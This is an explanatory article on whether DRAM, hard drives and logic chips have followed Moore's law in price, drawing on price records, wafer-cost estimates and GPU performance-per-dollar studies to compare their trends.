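# Do DRAM and hard drives follow Moore's law in price? Memory, storage and logic chips compared

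## What a price-performance trend measures

Price-performance is how much of something useful one dollar buys, such as operations per second from a processor or gigabytes of memory or storage. For computing hardware it has risen enormously since the 1950s, and forecasts of AI progress often assume that it will keep rising, so that a fixed budget will buy far more computation in ten years than it does today. But the budget has to cover whole computers, which need processors to calculate, memory to supply them with data, and storage to keep the data when the power is off. Each of these has its own price history. If memory or storage gets cheaper more slowly than processors do, it will make up a growing share of the total cost, and a forecast based on processors alone will be too optimistic.

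A logic chip, such as the processor in a laptop or the compute die of an AI accelerator, performs computations. (A die is a piece of silicon cut from a larger disc called a wafer.) It is made of transistors, microscopic switches that manufacturers print onto the wafer by the billion. Smaller transistors let manufacturers fit more of them on a chip, which generally lets the chip perform more operations per second.

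DRAM, short for dynamic random-access memory, is a computer's working memory. It holds the programs and data in use, which the processor can fetch in about 80 nanoseconds, and loses them when the power goes off. It stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. Manufacturers make both DRAM and logic chips on silicon wafers, with many of the same machines, which is the main reason to expect their prices to move together. PCs and ordinary servers use DRAM on standard DDR modules, while AI accelerators use a stacked form called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM.

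A hard drive stores bits as magnetised spots on spinning disks, and a head on a moving arm reads and writes them. It is far slower than DRAM, since the arm has to move and the disk has to turn, but it holds data without power and costs much less per gigabyte. The bits are not stored on silicon, so better ways of printing transistors do little to increase a drive's capacity, and if hard drives ever kept pace with chips, it was through other improvements.

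Some computer designers think memory has already fallen behind. Li, Abdurraman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memory Specialization*, argue that no technical roadmap leads to a lower cost per gigabyte for DRAM, or for SRAM, the faster memory on the logic chip, and that memory now dominates the cost of a system. *The Kernel's Write* (2026) gives two reasons for DRAM's growing share of server cost: servers need more of it as their processors gain cores, and its cost per bit has been flat for over a decade. Both papers also propose alternatives to DRAM, which is a motive for putting the case strongly. Checking that case requires separating density, cost and price, because each can follow a different trend.

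### Moore's observation

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the points showed the number of components per chip that gave the lowest manufacturing cost per component from 1959 to 1964. That number was doubling about every year.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained why the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. A chip's package costs about the same however many components it holds, so adding components lowers the package cost per component. But a chip with more components is also more likely to contain a fatal defect, and past a certain point the cost of scrapped chips exceeds the saving on packages. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip.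 Moore expected that number to rise to about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

Moore's law in its original form is a claim about components per chip. Moore separately forecast that a component would cost a tenth as much in 1970 as in 1965. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, calculates this as a fall of 37% a year and derives it from the assumptions that packaging dominated the cost of a chip and that the cost per chip would stay constant. Moore's own figures don't quite fit the assumption of a constant cost per chip, because the number of components rises twentyfold while the cost of each falls only tenfold, which doubles the cost of the chip.

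The number of components on a chip and the cost of each component were less closely linked by 1975, when Moore reviewed the trend. Components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1960, and he split the growth into three factors. Finer features had raised density 32 times, chips had become 20 times larger, and what he called cleverness in circuit and device design accounted for the remaining factor of about 100. A chip 20 times larger uses 20 times the silicon, and by 1975 fabrication on the wafer had overtaken packaging as the main expense. Larger chips therefore counted in full towards Moore's law but did not in themselves make components cheaper. Flamm remarks that a chip that kept up with the law could be as large as a pizza, and its components could cost more than before.

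Moore also slowed the forecast that year, to a doubling every two years. The version most people later quoted, a doubling every 18 months, came from memory chips. The first commercial DRAM chip, in 1970, held 1,024 bits. Each new generation arrived about three years after the last and held four times as much, which is the same rate. The industry measured Moore's law by DRAM, so asking in 1985 whether DRAM followed it would have been a little odd.

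### From density to cost, and from cost to price

To get from components to money one needs an accounting identity. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes it for any circuit element: the cost of processing an area of good silicon, multiplied by the area that one element takes up. For memory the same thing reads:

**cost per bit = cost of a processed wafer / (bits per wafer × yield)**

Yield is the fraction of the wafer's chips that work. Bits per wafer depends on bit density, the number of bits stored per unit of chip area. The identity covers only fabrication, not packaging, assembly or testing. Flamm considers those costs small for ordinary leading-edge chips, though they matter more for memory made of chips stacked and wired together.

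Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wafer costs $3,000 to process and has room for 10,000 gigabits, and that 90% of its chips work. A gigabit then costs 3,000 / (10,000 × 0.9), or 33.3 cents. The maker then moves to a new node, or generation of the manufacturing process, which doubles the density. The new node needs more steps and more expensive machines, which raise the cost of a wafer by 40% to $4,200. If 90% of the chips still work, a gigabit costs 4,200 / (20,000 × 0.9), or 23.3 cents, which is 30% less than before even though density has doubled.

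A lower yield or a more expensive wafer can cancel even that saving. If the new process starts with a yield of 63% instead of 90%, a gigabit initially costs 33.3 cents again. If the wafer costs twice as much, doubling the density doesn't reduce the cost per gigabit, even at a 90% yield.

For decades, each new node cut the width of the smallest feature by about 30%, which halved the area per element (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Processing cost per area rose at each node, but better yields and occasional moves to larger wafers offset the increase, and Flamm treats the net cost per area as roughly constant. Cost per element therefore halved with each node, which meant a decline of 21% a year when nodes were three years apart and almost 30% a year when they were two years apart, as they were from the mid-1990s. Actual prices before 1985 fell even faster, in part because designers also found tighter layouts.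 The last move to larger wafers came around 2002. The industry had planned another, to 450-millimetre wafers, but it had not happened as of 2020. Without it, only better yields can offset a rise in processing cost.

Density can therefore rise without cost falling, and *The Future of Memory* (2025) argues that this is true of DRAM. According to the paper, newer nodes still shrink the memory cell but no longer reduce its cost, mainly because the capacitors have become so expensive to etch. In that case, a chart of bits per chip would show progress even though buyers got no more memory for their money.

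Price equals cost plus the maker's margin, and the margin changes with supply and demand. When buyers want more DRAM than factories can produce, the price can double with no change in the manufacturing process. When makers have built too much capacity, it can fall close to cost or below it. *The Kernel's Write* argues that the current price spike, set off by AI demand, may pass as suppliers add capacity, while the plateau in cost per bit will remain. Price can also keep falling for some years while cost stays flat, but only until margins can shrink no further. Over a decade or more, price should track cost, but over two or three years it is risky to infer one from the other.

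### Rates, halving times and inflation

Sources quote price trends in several forms. If a price falls by a fraction r each year, then after t years it stands at (1 − r)^t of its starting value. Setting that equal to a half or to a tenth and solving for t gives

**halving time = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r)**

**tenfold time = ln 10 / −ln(1 − r)**

where the tenfold time is the number of years a price takes to fall to a tenth.

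| Annual decline | Halving time (years) | Tenfold time (years) | What a dollar buys after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 21.9 | 2.9 times as much |
| 15% | 4.3 | 14.2 | 5.1 times as much |
| 36% | 1.6 | 5.2 | 87 times as much |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1,024 times as much |

The middle rows use real rates. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* estimates that DRAM prices have fallen by about 36% a year over the long run and about 15% a year since 2010. The last column shows how much this difference matters to a forecast. After ten years, the faster rate gives about 17 times as much memory per dollar as the slower one.

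When a price falls 36% a year, price-performance rises 56% a year, not 36%, because a dollar buys 1/0.64 times as much. A gain per node converts to an annual rate that depends on how often new nodes arrive. The 30% saving per node in the worked example works out to 16% a year if nodes arrive every two years and 11% if they arrive every three. A tenfold improvement in price-performance would take 13 years in the first case and 19 in the second.

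A price trend also depends on whether prices are adjusted for inflation. A nominal price is the number on the price tag. A real price corrects for inflation, usually with the US Consumer Price Index, which tracks the price of a broad basket of household goods and services. With inflation at 3%, a nominal fall of 15% a year is a real fall of 17.5% (0.85 / 1.03 = 0.825), and the time for a tenfold fall drops from 14.2 years to 12.0. For a nominal fall of 36% a year, it drops only from 5.2 years to 4.8. Inflation matters more for slow trends, so the choice between nominal and real dollars has become more important as price declines have slowed. AI Impacts and Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) both use constant 2020 dollars.

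### The McCallum record

Both of those sources draw on price lists compiled by John C. McCallum, a retired professor of computer science. He spent years recording memory and disk drive prices, and his lists became the standard long record, with data from 1957 onward for memory and 1956 onward for disks. Forecasters have long used them. For example, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's chart *Magnetic Data Storage, Bits per Dollar* includes McCallum's disk prices among its sources.

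McCallum wrote in a companion list of flash memory (the kind in solid-state drives), which Maleval (2014) linked to in *Document*, that he generally chose the lowest-priced devices he could find. His memory table shows the same habit. Its entries for the 1980s come largely from advertisements in the magazine *BYTE*, and those for the 2010s from the online shop Newegg. Each entry gives a date, a size and a price.

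McCallum's website has since gone offline. In his last post, he wrote that he was getting older and needed to hand the work to the next generation. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) includes his memory table in an appendix, and the Internet Archive holds copies of the site. Stanford's Differentiated Access Memories (DAM) project, a five-year research programme on how computers should manage different kinds of memory, has taken over collecting the prices. Its *Memory Prices* page uses McCallum's figures up to mid-2024, then Amazon prices from the tracking service Keepa, taking the cheapest new consumer memory module each month. For hard drives, it takes the cheapest new consumer drive sold by Amazon itself. Prices are nominal by default, with an option for constant 2024 dollars.

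The memory series starts in 1957, but the first row that McCallum labelled as DRAM dates from April 1975, so the early part of a "DRAM trend since 1957" tracks other technologies. The first entry is a transistor circuit at $392 for a single byte, which scales up to $411 billion per gigabyte, a quantity nobody could have bought. Magnetic core memory for IBM machines follows. The 1975 DRAM row is a 4-kilobyte board for the Altair 8800, a hobbyist computer. Some later rows include the price of other parts as well as memory. For most of 1986, the table repeats one offer of an expansion board at $568.50, of which the memory chips made up $318.60. Errors of this size barely show on a line that falls by a factor of billions, but they could easily distort a rate fitted to two or three years.

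The change of source in 2024 is a smaller problem of the same sort, since the cheapest listing on Amazon may not match the cheapest one McCallum would have found. Stanford's DAM project also notes that McCallum counted memory in binary megabytes. This shifts his figures by about 2.4% relative to the later ones, which is negligible for a trend.

A more serious problem is that the cheapest retail price shows neither the average price nor the contract prices that large buyers, such as cloud companies, negotiate with memory makers, usually by the quarter. AI Impacts compared McCallum's series with average DRAM prices from the market research firm Objective Analysis and found that the averages fell about three percentage points a year more slowly. The two rates are reassuringly close, but AI Impacts could not establish where the firm's data came from or whether they were independent of McCallum's.

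Price per gigabyte also leaves out quality, since a gigabyte of slow memory counts the same as a gigabyte of fast memory. Ma and Patterson compared the price of capacity with the price of bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, for DDR4, a recent generation of standard DRAM. From 2022 to 2025, the price of capacity fell to 54% of its starting level and the price of bandwidth fell to 45%. Price per gigabyte therefore understates the improvement for buyers who care about speed.

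The record also contains no information on the maker's cost. In June 2016 McCallum's cheapest offer was 16 gigabytes for $44.99. In December 2017 it was $115.99 for the same amount of slightly slower memory, and in July 2019 it was $44.99 again. The cost of making a bit is very unlikely to have risen by a factor of two and a half and then fallen all the way back. Some charts hide such price increases. HolonIQ's *Computing efficiency has halved every 1.5 years over the last 60 years* (2023) plots the lowest price recorded up to each year, so its line can never rise, and a shortage that more than doubles the price of memory looks like a pause in the decline.

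## Logic chips: transistors and computation per dollar

Memory and storage have fallen behind only if logic chips have become cheaper faster. The rate for logic depends on whether one counts transistors or computation. The cost of a transistor has barely fallen on recent nodes and may now be rising, while computation per dollar has kept growing by between a third and a half each year.

### Why transistors tolerate shrinking

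An inverter, the simplest logic circuit, has two transistors that work as switches. One connects the output to the supply voltage when the input is low, and the other connects it to ground when the input is high, so the output is the opposite of the input.

Suppose, using invented numbers, the supply is 0.7 volts and noise has reduced an incoming 1 to 0.55 volts. That is still enough to switch on the transistor to ground and switch off the other, so the output drops to almost exactly 0 volts. The next inverter turns this into a full 0.7 volts. Each new signal gets its energy from the power supply, not from the old signal, so small errors don't build up along the chain. *The Future of Memory* gives this restoration at every stage as the reason logic avoids the problem that has stopped SRAM from shrinking.

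A logic transistor doesn't have to hold a fixed amount of charge. A smaller transistor passes less current, but the transistor it drives is smaller too and needs less charge to switch. The capacitor in a DRAM cell, however, must keep enough charge for a circuit to detect later.

Transistors have still become harder to shrink. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*, put recent gains in logic density at 30–40% every two years, or 14–18% a year. In the decades when each node halved the area of a transistor, density rose 100% per node.

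### Density, wafer price and cost per transistor

Manufacturers name logic nodes after a length in nanometres, but the name no longer matches the spacing of the transistors. On the "5 nm" node of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, neighbouring transistor gates sit 51 nanometres apart, according to Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*

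TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so any series of costs rests on estimates. The website Live in the Future compiled one from press reports, conference talks and published densities. The series is rough, but it covers two decades using a single method.

| Node | First production | Wafer price | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 | 2.5 | $11.30 |
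| 40 nm | 2009 | $2,600 | 8.5 | $4.32 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 | 15.3 | $2.77 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | $4,600 | 28.9 | $2.25 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 | 91.2 | $1.55 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 | 171.3 | $1.32 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $20,000 | 291.8 | $0.97 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | $30,000 | 358.5 | $1.18 |

The last column is the price of a wafer divided by the number of transistors that would fit on it, ignoring defective chips. Over 21 years density rose 143-fold and the wafer price 15-fold, so the cost per transistor fell to about a tenth of what it was. The decline averaged 18% a year up to the 28 nm node and 9% a year from there to 3 nm. At 2 nm the cost rose by 22%.

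The table's densities for the newer nodes are probably too high. TSMC announced that logic on its 5 nm node would be 84% denser than on 7 nm, and the table assumes about that gain. Patel and Ahmad, citing the newsletter Angstronomics, put the real gain at 52%, which would make a billion transistors cost $1.63 at 5 nm, slightly more than at 7 nm. For N3E, the version of 3 nm that most of TSMC's customers were expected to use, Patel and Ahmad give a gain of 56% at best and about 30% for most designs, which would put the cost at 3 nm between $1.31 and $1.57. By these estimates, the cost per transistor fell by at most 15% between 2018 and 2022, and possibly not at all.

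### Has the cost per transistor stalled?

Or-Bach, who runs the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm. Milind Shah of Google agreed at a 2023 conference. Each new node used to cut the cost to about 0.7 times its previous level, but Shah said it had been flat since 28 nm. His figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, even showed that the cost of 100 million gates (small logic circuits such as the inverter) had risen since 2012. Or-Bach has a commercial reason to think that shrinking has run its course, since his company offers an alternative, but Google does not, and it knows what a large customer pays because it designs its own AI chips.

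A 2020 model by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also suggests a stall, though at a later node. CSET estimated that a wafer cost $9,346 at the 7 nm node and $16,988 at 5 nm. The higher wafer price cancelled the gain in density, so the same large chip cost an estimated $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm.

Jones (2020) argued in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* that CSET's wafer prices were too low for old nodes and too high for new ones. CSET assumed that capital loses about 25% of its value a year, while TSMC writes off its equipment in equal parts over five years and charges nothing after that. Jones's company sells its own cost models, but he had checked them against TSMC's accounts. If he is right, moving from 7 nm to 5 nm saved more than CSET estimated. He also noted that the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half once the equipment has been written off,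 and that TSMC passes only part of this saving on to customers. A new node therefore looks least economical in its first years, when analysts are most likely to compare it with an older one.

In 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote in the newsletter SemiAnalysis that the cost per transistor was still falling at both 3 nm and 2 nm. Two years earlier, Patel and Ahmad had been less optimistic in the same newsletter. They calculated that N3E wafers cost about 35% more than 5 nm wafers, so a design with the full 56% gain in density got about 15% more transistors per dollar. They called this the weakest improvement from any major node in more than 50 years. Most designs would gain only about 30% in density, which would leave their cost per transistor roughly flat.

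Whether Moore's law still makes transistors cheaper depends heavily on the price of the wafer. The research institute Epoch AI estimates $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer and $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, an increase of 14%, compared with 35% at Patel and Ahmad's prices. For a chip that gains 30% in density, the cost per transistor would fall by 12% at Epoch's prices but rise by 4% at Patel and Ahmad's. Epoch's ranges, $16,000–19,000 for 5 nm and $17,000–22,000 for 3 nm, are wide enough to allow either result.

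The evidence for a rise in cost per transistor is stronger at 2 nm. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* cites press reports of about $30,000 per wafer, against $18,000–20,000 at 3 nm, and of up to $45,000 for A16, the next node. Density would have to rise by at least 50% to offset the higher wafer price at 2 nm, but Patel and colleagues estimate that it has recently risen by 30–40% every two years. Their claim about 2 nm is hard to reconcile with these prices, unless large customers pay much less than reported.

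*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a cost model of large AI chips. Bajarin estimates about $5.40 per billion transistors at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, and considers anything from the high single digits to the low teens plausible for A16. These figures are well above those in the table, partly because large chips lose much of their output to defects. He attributes the rise mainly to the cost of factories. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at 5 nm and will cost $28–30 billion at 2 nm and A16, because new transistor designs make much of the old equipment useless. The model is proprietary, and Bajarin trusts the direction of the trend more than the exact amounts.

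The price per transistor most likely fell more slowly after 28 nm, fell little or not at all from 7 nm to 3 nm, and rose at 2 nm. Most of these estimates are of TSMC's prices, not its costs, so some of the rise at 2 nm may be extra profit that TSMC can earn while demand for AI chips exceeds supply.

### Computation per dollar

People who train AI models care about how many operations per second they get for a dollar, not how many transistors. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of the AI chips bought each quarter had grown by 49% a year since the start of 2023, after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66%, and the estimate without the inflation adjustment is 45%.

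For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided it by what buyers spent on them:

**performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)**

The average covers 24 chip models, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32.0 billion on Nvidia's GB300, which gave 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's previous flagship, the H100, at its 2025 price. They spent $15.5 billion on the GB200, which gave 1.76 times as much, and $12.6 billion on other chips, which averaged 3.0 times as much. The weighted average was 2.3 times, up from 0.92 times in the first quarter of 2023.

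Performance per dollar grew only about 40% a year from the first of those quarters to the last. Epoch AI's 49% is the slope of a trend line through all 12 quarters, which is steeper because the improvement came late. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Because one product generation accounts for most of the trend, it is weak evidence for a long forecast.

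The performance figures are theoretical peaks from specification sheets, and real programs often run far below them, for example because memory can't deliver data fast enough. The prices cover the chip module, including its memory, but not the rest of the server. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI, so the series describes a product that is part logic and part DRAM.

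Longer records show slower growth. In an earlier study of 470 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models) released from 2006 to 2021, Epoch AI found that 32-bit operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For GPUs commonly used by machine-learning researchers, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the difference was not statistically significant. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimated separate rates for 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, using data on 102 Nvidia models from 2007 to 2025.

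| Series | Period | Growth in performance per dollar, per year | Equivalent fall in the price of computation, per year | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% | 25% | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI, GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 40% | 28% | 6.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% | 24% | 8.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 29% | 6.7 |
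| Epoch AI, AI chips bought | 2023–2025 | 49% | 33% | 5.8 |

For GPUs in general, the two 32-bit series agree closely, although one covers all the main GPU makers and the other only Nvidia's datacenter products. Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal prices, so their 41% should be compared with Epoch's nominal 45% rather than its 49%. The difference between 41% and 45% is well within the uncertainty of a 12-quarter trend, so the recent figures don't prove that progress has sped up.

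Earlier estimates varied more, from a doubling every 1.5 years to one every 4.4 years among those Epoch AI reviewed for its GPU study. Epoch's Rahman (2024) estimated that performance per dollar improves around 30% each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that some previous studies underestimated 16-bit progress because they counted the specialised circuits for AI arithmetic separately from the rest of the chip.

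### Where the gain in computation came from

Performance per dollar is the number of transistors a dollar buys multiplied by the operations each transistor performs per second. No source divides the growth exactly between the two factors, but the evidence on transistor costs limits how much the first can explain. On the table's figures, which are probably too favourable to recent nodes, the cost per transistor fell by 9% a year between 28 nm and 3 nm. A dollar therefore bought 10% more transistors each year, far short of the 31–49% annual growth in performance per dollar. Newer chips have many more transistors, and Blackwell chips join two pieces of silicon because a single piece can't get much larger, but buyers pay for the extra silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that release prices rose by 15% a year.

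Lower-precision arithmetic accounts for an important part of the rest. A calculation with 16-bit numbers needs smaller circuits and moves half as much data as one with 32-bit numbers, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. GPUs before 2016 had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those GPUs' 32-bit speed in both series. The difference between 41% and 31% a year therefore roughly measures how much the switch to 16 bits added.

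Epoch AI's 49% excludes most of this effect, because Epoch measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second gets the same score as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. The GB300 is an exception. Its processor, the B300, handles 4-bit numbers about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit numbers, rather than twice as fast, and Epoch's price and performance figures imply that it scored the chip on its 4-bit speed. If it were scored on its 8-bit speed, the GB300 would give about 1.5 times the performance per dollar of an H100 instead of 2.33 times, which is less than the older GB200 gives. Growth between the first and last quarters would then be about 30% a year instead of 40%. The 30% figure is the better guide for buyers whose models don't work well in 4 bits.

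This source of progress is also close to exhausted. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which give roughly an eightfold speedup that can't be repeated starting from 4 bits.

Changes in architecture, meaning how designers arrange the transistors, accounted for much of the remainder. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add small grids of numbers. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, while each of the first tensor cores performed 64 of each. Tensor cores and the 16-bit hardware from the year before together raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. More such gains may follow, but they depend on new ideas rather than on transistors shrinking on a regular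 schedule.

Price changes can also raise or lower performance per dollar without any technical progress. The H100's score in Epoch AI's data rose from 0.80 in early 2023 to 1.00 in late 2025, although the chip stayed the same. Epoch assumed that the chip's price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, and inflation accounts for the rest of the rise. Google's TPU v6e has the highest score, 5.88 in the last quarter of 2025, partly because Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large margin. If more AI companies designed their own chips, the average score would rise even if those chips were no better than Nvidia's.

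### SRAM, the part of a logic chip that stopped shrinking

For decades, SRAM (static random-access memory), the fast memory on the logic chip, got smaller with each node. It is made of the same transistors as the logic around it, so one would expect it to shrink at the same rate.

Each SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters in a loop, where the output of each is the input of the other. If one output is high, it keeps the other low, which keeps the first one high. The remaining two transistors connect the loop to the wires that read and write it.

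The loop stays stable only if the two inverters are closely matched. When transistors are only a few dozen atoms across in places, small random manufacturing differences change the voltage at which each one switches on. In ordinary logic this usually does little harm, because the next stage restores the signal. In an SRAM cell it makes one side of the loop stronger than the other, which reduces the margin for error, so reading the cell can flip the bit. As Li and colleagues explain, the balance between transistor size and switching voltage gets harder to keep at smaller nodes and lower operating voltages. A chip with 100 megabytes of SRAM has more than 800 million of these cells, so even very rare mismatches matter.

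According to Li and colleagues, SRAM cells have hardly shrunk since the 7 nm node. Patel and Ahmad report that a cell covers 0.021 square micrometres on TSMC's 5 nm node and 0.0199 on the original version of its 3 nm node, a reduction of 5% where TSMC had first promised 20%. The later N3E version went back to 0.021 because the smaller cell was too hard to manufacture reliably.

Logic could also shrink in a way that SRAM could not. Transistors on these nodes carry current through thin vertical fins, and designers made logic circuits shorter by using fewer fins in each transistor. TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* gives this as a reason SRAM has trailed logic since 2018.

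If an SRAM cell stays the same size while wafers get more expensive, SRAM gets more expensive. At the 31.8 megabits per square millimetre that Patel and Ahmad calculate for 5 nm, a gigabyte of SRAM takes up about 258 square millimetres. At Epoch's wafer prices, that much silicon costs $64 at 5 nm and $73 at 3 nm, before counting defects.

This also raises the cost of the whole chip. TSMC's example of a typical chip is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, which shrink very little. Moving it from 5 nm to N3E makes it only about 1.3 times as dense, and the SRAM then fills 39% of the area instead of 30%. Many designers therefore split their chips, putting the logic on the newest node and the SRAM on an older, cheaper one.

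## DRAM prices from 1957 to 2026

DRAM followed Moore's law in price for decades but then stopped doing so. In McCallum's price list, which Stanford's DAM project now continues, the cheapest gigabyte of memory cost about $880,000 in January 1985, $5 in February 2012 and $2.15 in November 2022. The price fell by 36% a year from 1985 to 2012, faster than the price of GPU computation has fallen since 2006, but by just under 8% a year from 2012 to 2022.

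### The long decline and the slowdown

AI Impacts fitted exponential trends to McCallum's prices and to the average prices from Objective Analysis, both in 2020 dollars.

| Series | Period | Fall per year, whole period | Tenfold time (years) | Fall per year since 2010 | Tenfold time since 2010 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum, cheapest offers | 1957–2018 | 36% | 5.1 | 15% | 14 |
| Objective Analysis, average price | 1991–2019 | 33% | 5.8 | 12% | 18.5 |

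AI Impacts read the second series off a graph in a blog post, using a tool that extracts numbers from charts, so its values are approximate. In both series, the time prices took to fall tenfold roughly tripled after 2010. If the two series really are independent, the slowdown can't be explained by where McCallum looked for low prices.

The entries before April 1975 are not for DRAM, but excluding them makes little difference to the long-run rate. Before adjusting for inflation, the price fell by 37% a year from the first entry in 1957 to January 1985, and by 36% a year from then to February 2012.

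Both the fast and slow rates of price decline are close to what the growth in bit density would predict. At its fastest, according to Patel and colleagues, DRAM density doubled every 18 months. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stays constant, that halves the cost per bit every 18 months, a fall of 37% a year. In the decade to 2024 density only doubled, which on the same assumption lowers the cost per bit by 7% a year. The match is partly luck, since processing costs and profit margins also changed. Still, it suggests that the price decline slowed mainly because density grew more slowly. The main reason for the slower growth is that the capacitor in each cell has become very hard to shrink.

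The cost of a logic transistor fell about as slowly, by perhaps 9% a year between 2011 and 2022. Computation kept getting cheaper much faster because designers found ways to get more operations out of each transistor. A gigabyte offers no such opening, because storing eight billion bits takes eight billion cells however one arranges them. (Smaller number formats do let an AI model fit into fewer gigabytes, but they don't make a gigabyte cheaper.)

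A dollar bought 2.3 times as much memory in November 2022 as in February 2012. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount of GPU computation a dollar buys grew 31–41% a year, which would compound to an 18-fold to 40-fold increase over the same period.

### How the choice of dates changes the rate

The figure of 8% a year depends heavily on its start and end dates. The cheapest memory in McCallum's data cost $2.81 per gigabyte in June 2016 and $7.25 in December 2017, so moving either end of the trend from one of these months to the other changes the rate considerably.

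| From | To | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 ($5.00) | June 2016 ($2.81) | −12% |
| February 2012 ($5.00) | December 2017 ($7.25) | +7% |
| June 2016 ($2.81) | November 2022 ($2.15) | −4% |
| December 2017 ($7.25) | November 2022 ($2.15) | −22% |
| February 2012 ($5.00) | November 2022 ($2.15) | −8% |

The size of the effect is easy to work out. If the price at one end of a period of t years stands at k times its trend, the estimated annual rate is wrong by roughly

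**error in the annual rate ≈ ln k / t**

The price at the end of 2017 was 2.6 times the price in mid-2016, a difference of about 0.95 in the natural log of the price. An error of that size at one end point shifts the calculated annual rate by 19 percentage points over five years, nearly 10 over ten years and about 3 over thirty. A badly chosen end point therefore has relatively little effect on the long-run figure of 36%, but two prices ten years apart aren't enough to reliably distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 15%.

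Trend lines fitted through all the points, such as the ones AI Impacts used, are less sensitive to market swings than a rate calculated from two prices. But a period of eight or nine years includes only two or three swings, so their timing still affects the slope.

This largely explains why published claims about the recent trend look incompatible. According to *The Kernel's Write*, DRAM's cost per bit has been flat for over a decade. AI Impacts found that the price had fallen 15% a year since 2010. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had fallen by an order of magnitude in a decade, which is 21% a year.

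AI Impacts' figure is higher than 8% mostly because its period starts two years earlier, when prices were still falling quickly. On McCallum's list, the price was higher at the end of 2017 than in February 2012, so much of the decline AI Impacts measured probably came before 2012. Inflation accounts for some of the remaining difference. With inflation at 2.5% a year, the 8% fall becomes about 10% in real terms.

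"Flat" is roughly accurate for the period starting in 2016. Patel and colleagues report that 16-gigabit chips cost around $3 per gigabyte when makers first sold them in high volume, about eight years before the article, then peaked at nearly $5 and fell back to about $3. But the lowest price on McCallum's list more than halved from 2012, so over a decade starting that year, prices fell slowly rather than staying flat. *The Kernel's Write* also refers to cost rather than price.

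The tenfold fall is the hardest of the three claims to believe. McCallum's price was $2.15 in November 2022, so a tenfold fall would have had to start from $21.50, more than four times the price in February 2012. The claim also conflicts with two other figures in the same article, which gives a price of about $3 at both the start and end of an eight-year period and says density only doubled in ten years. If a wafer holds twice as many bits, the cost per bit can fall tenfold only if the wafer costs about a fifth as much to process, and nobody claims that it does. The claim could hold for a decade that began well before 2012. For the years since then, the best single figure is a fall of about 8% a year in the nominal price, though equally reasonable start and end dates could change it by several percentage points in either direction.

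### Why DRAM prices boom and bust

The jump from $2.81 to $7.25 and back was an ordinary memory cycle. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* describes the usual sequence: demand grows, prices rise, buyers cut back, makers expand production, and the market returns to balance. A new memory factory typically takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, so new supply arrives well after the buyers who needed it have paid the high prices or gone without. Makers also tend to build at the same time, since they all see the same high prices.

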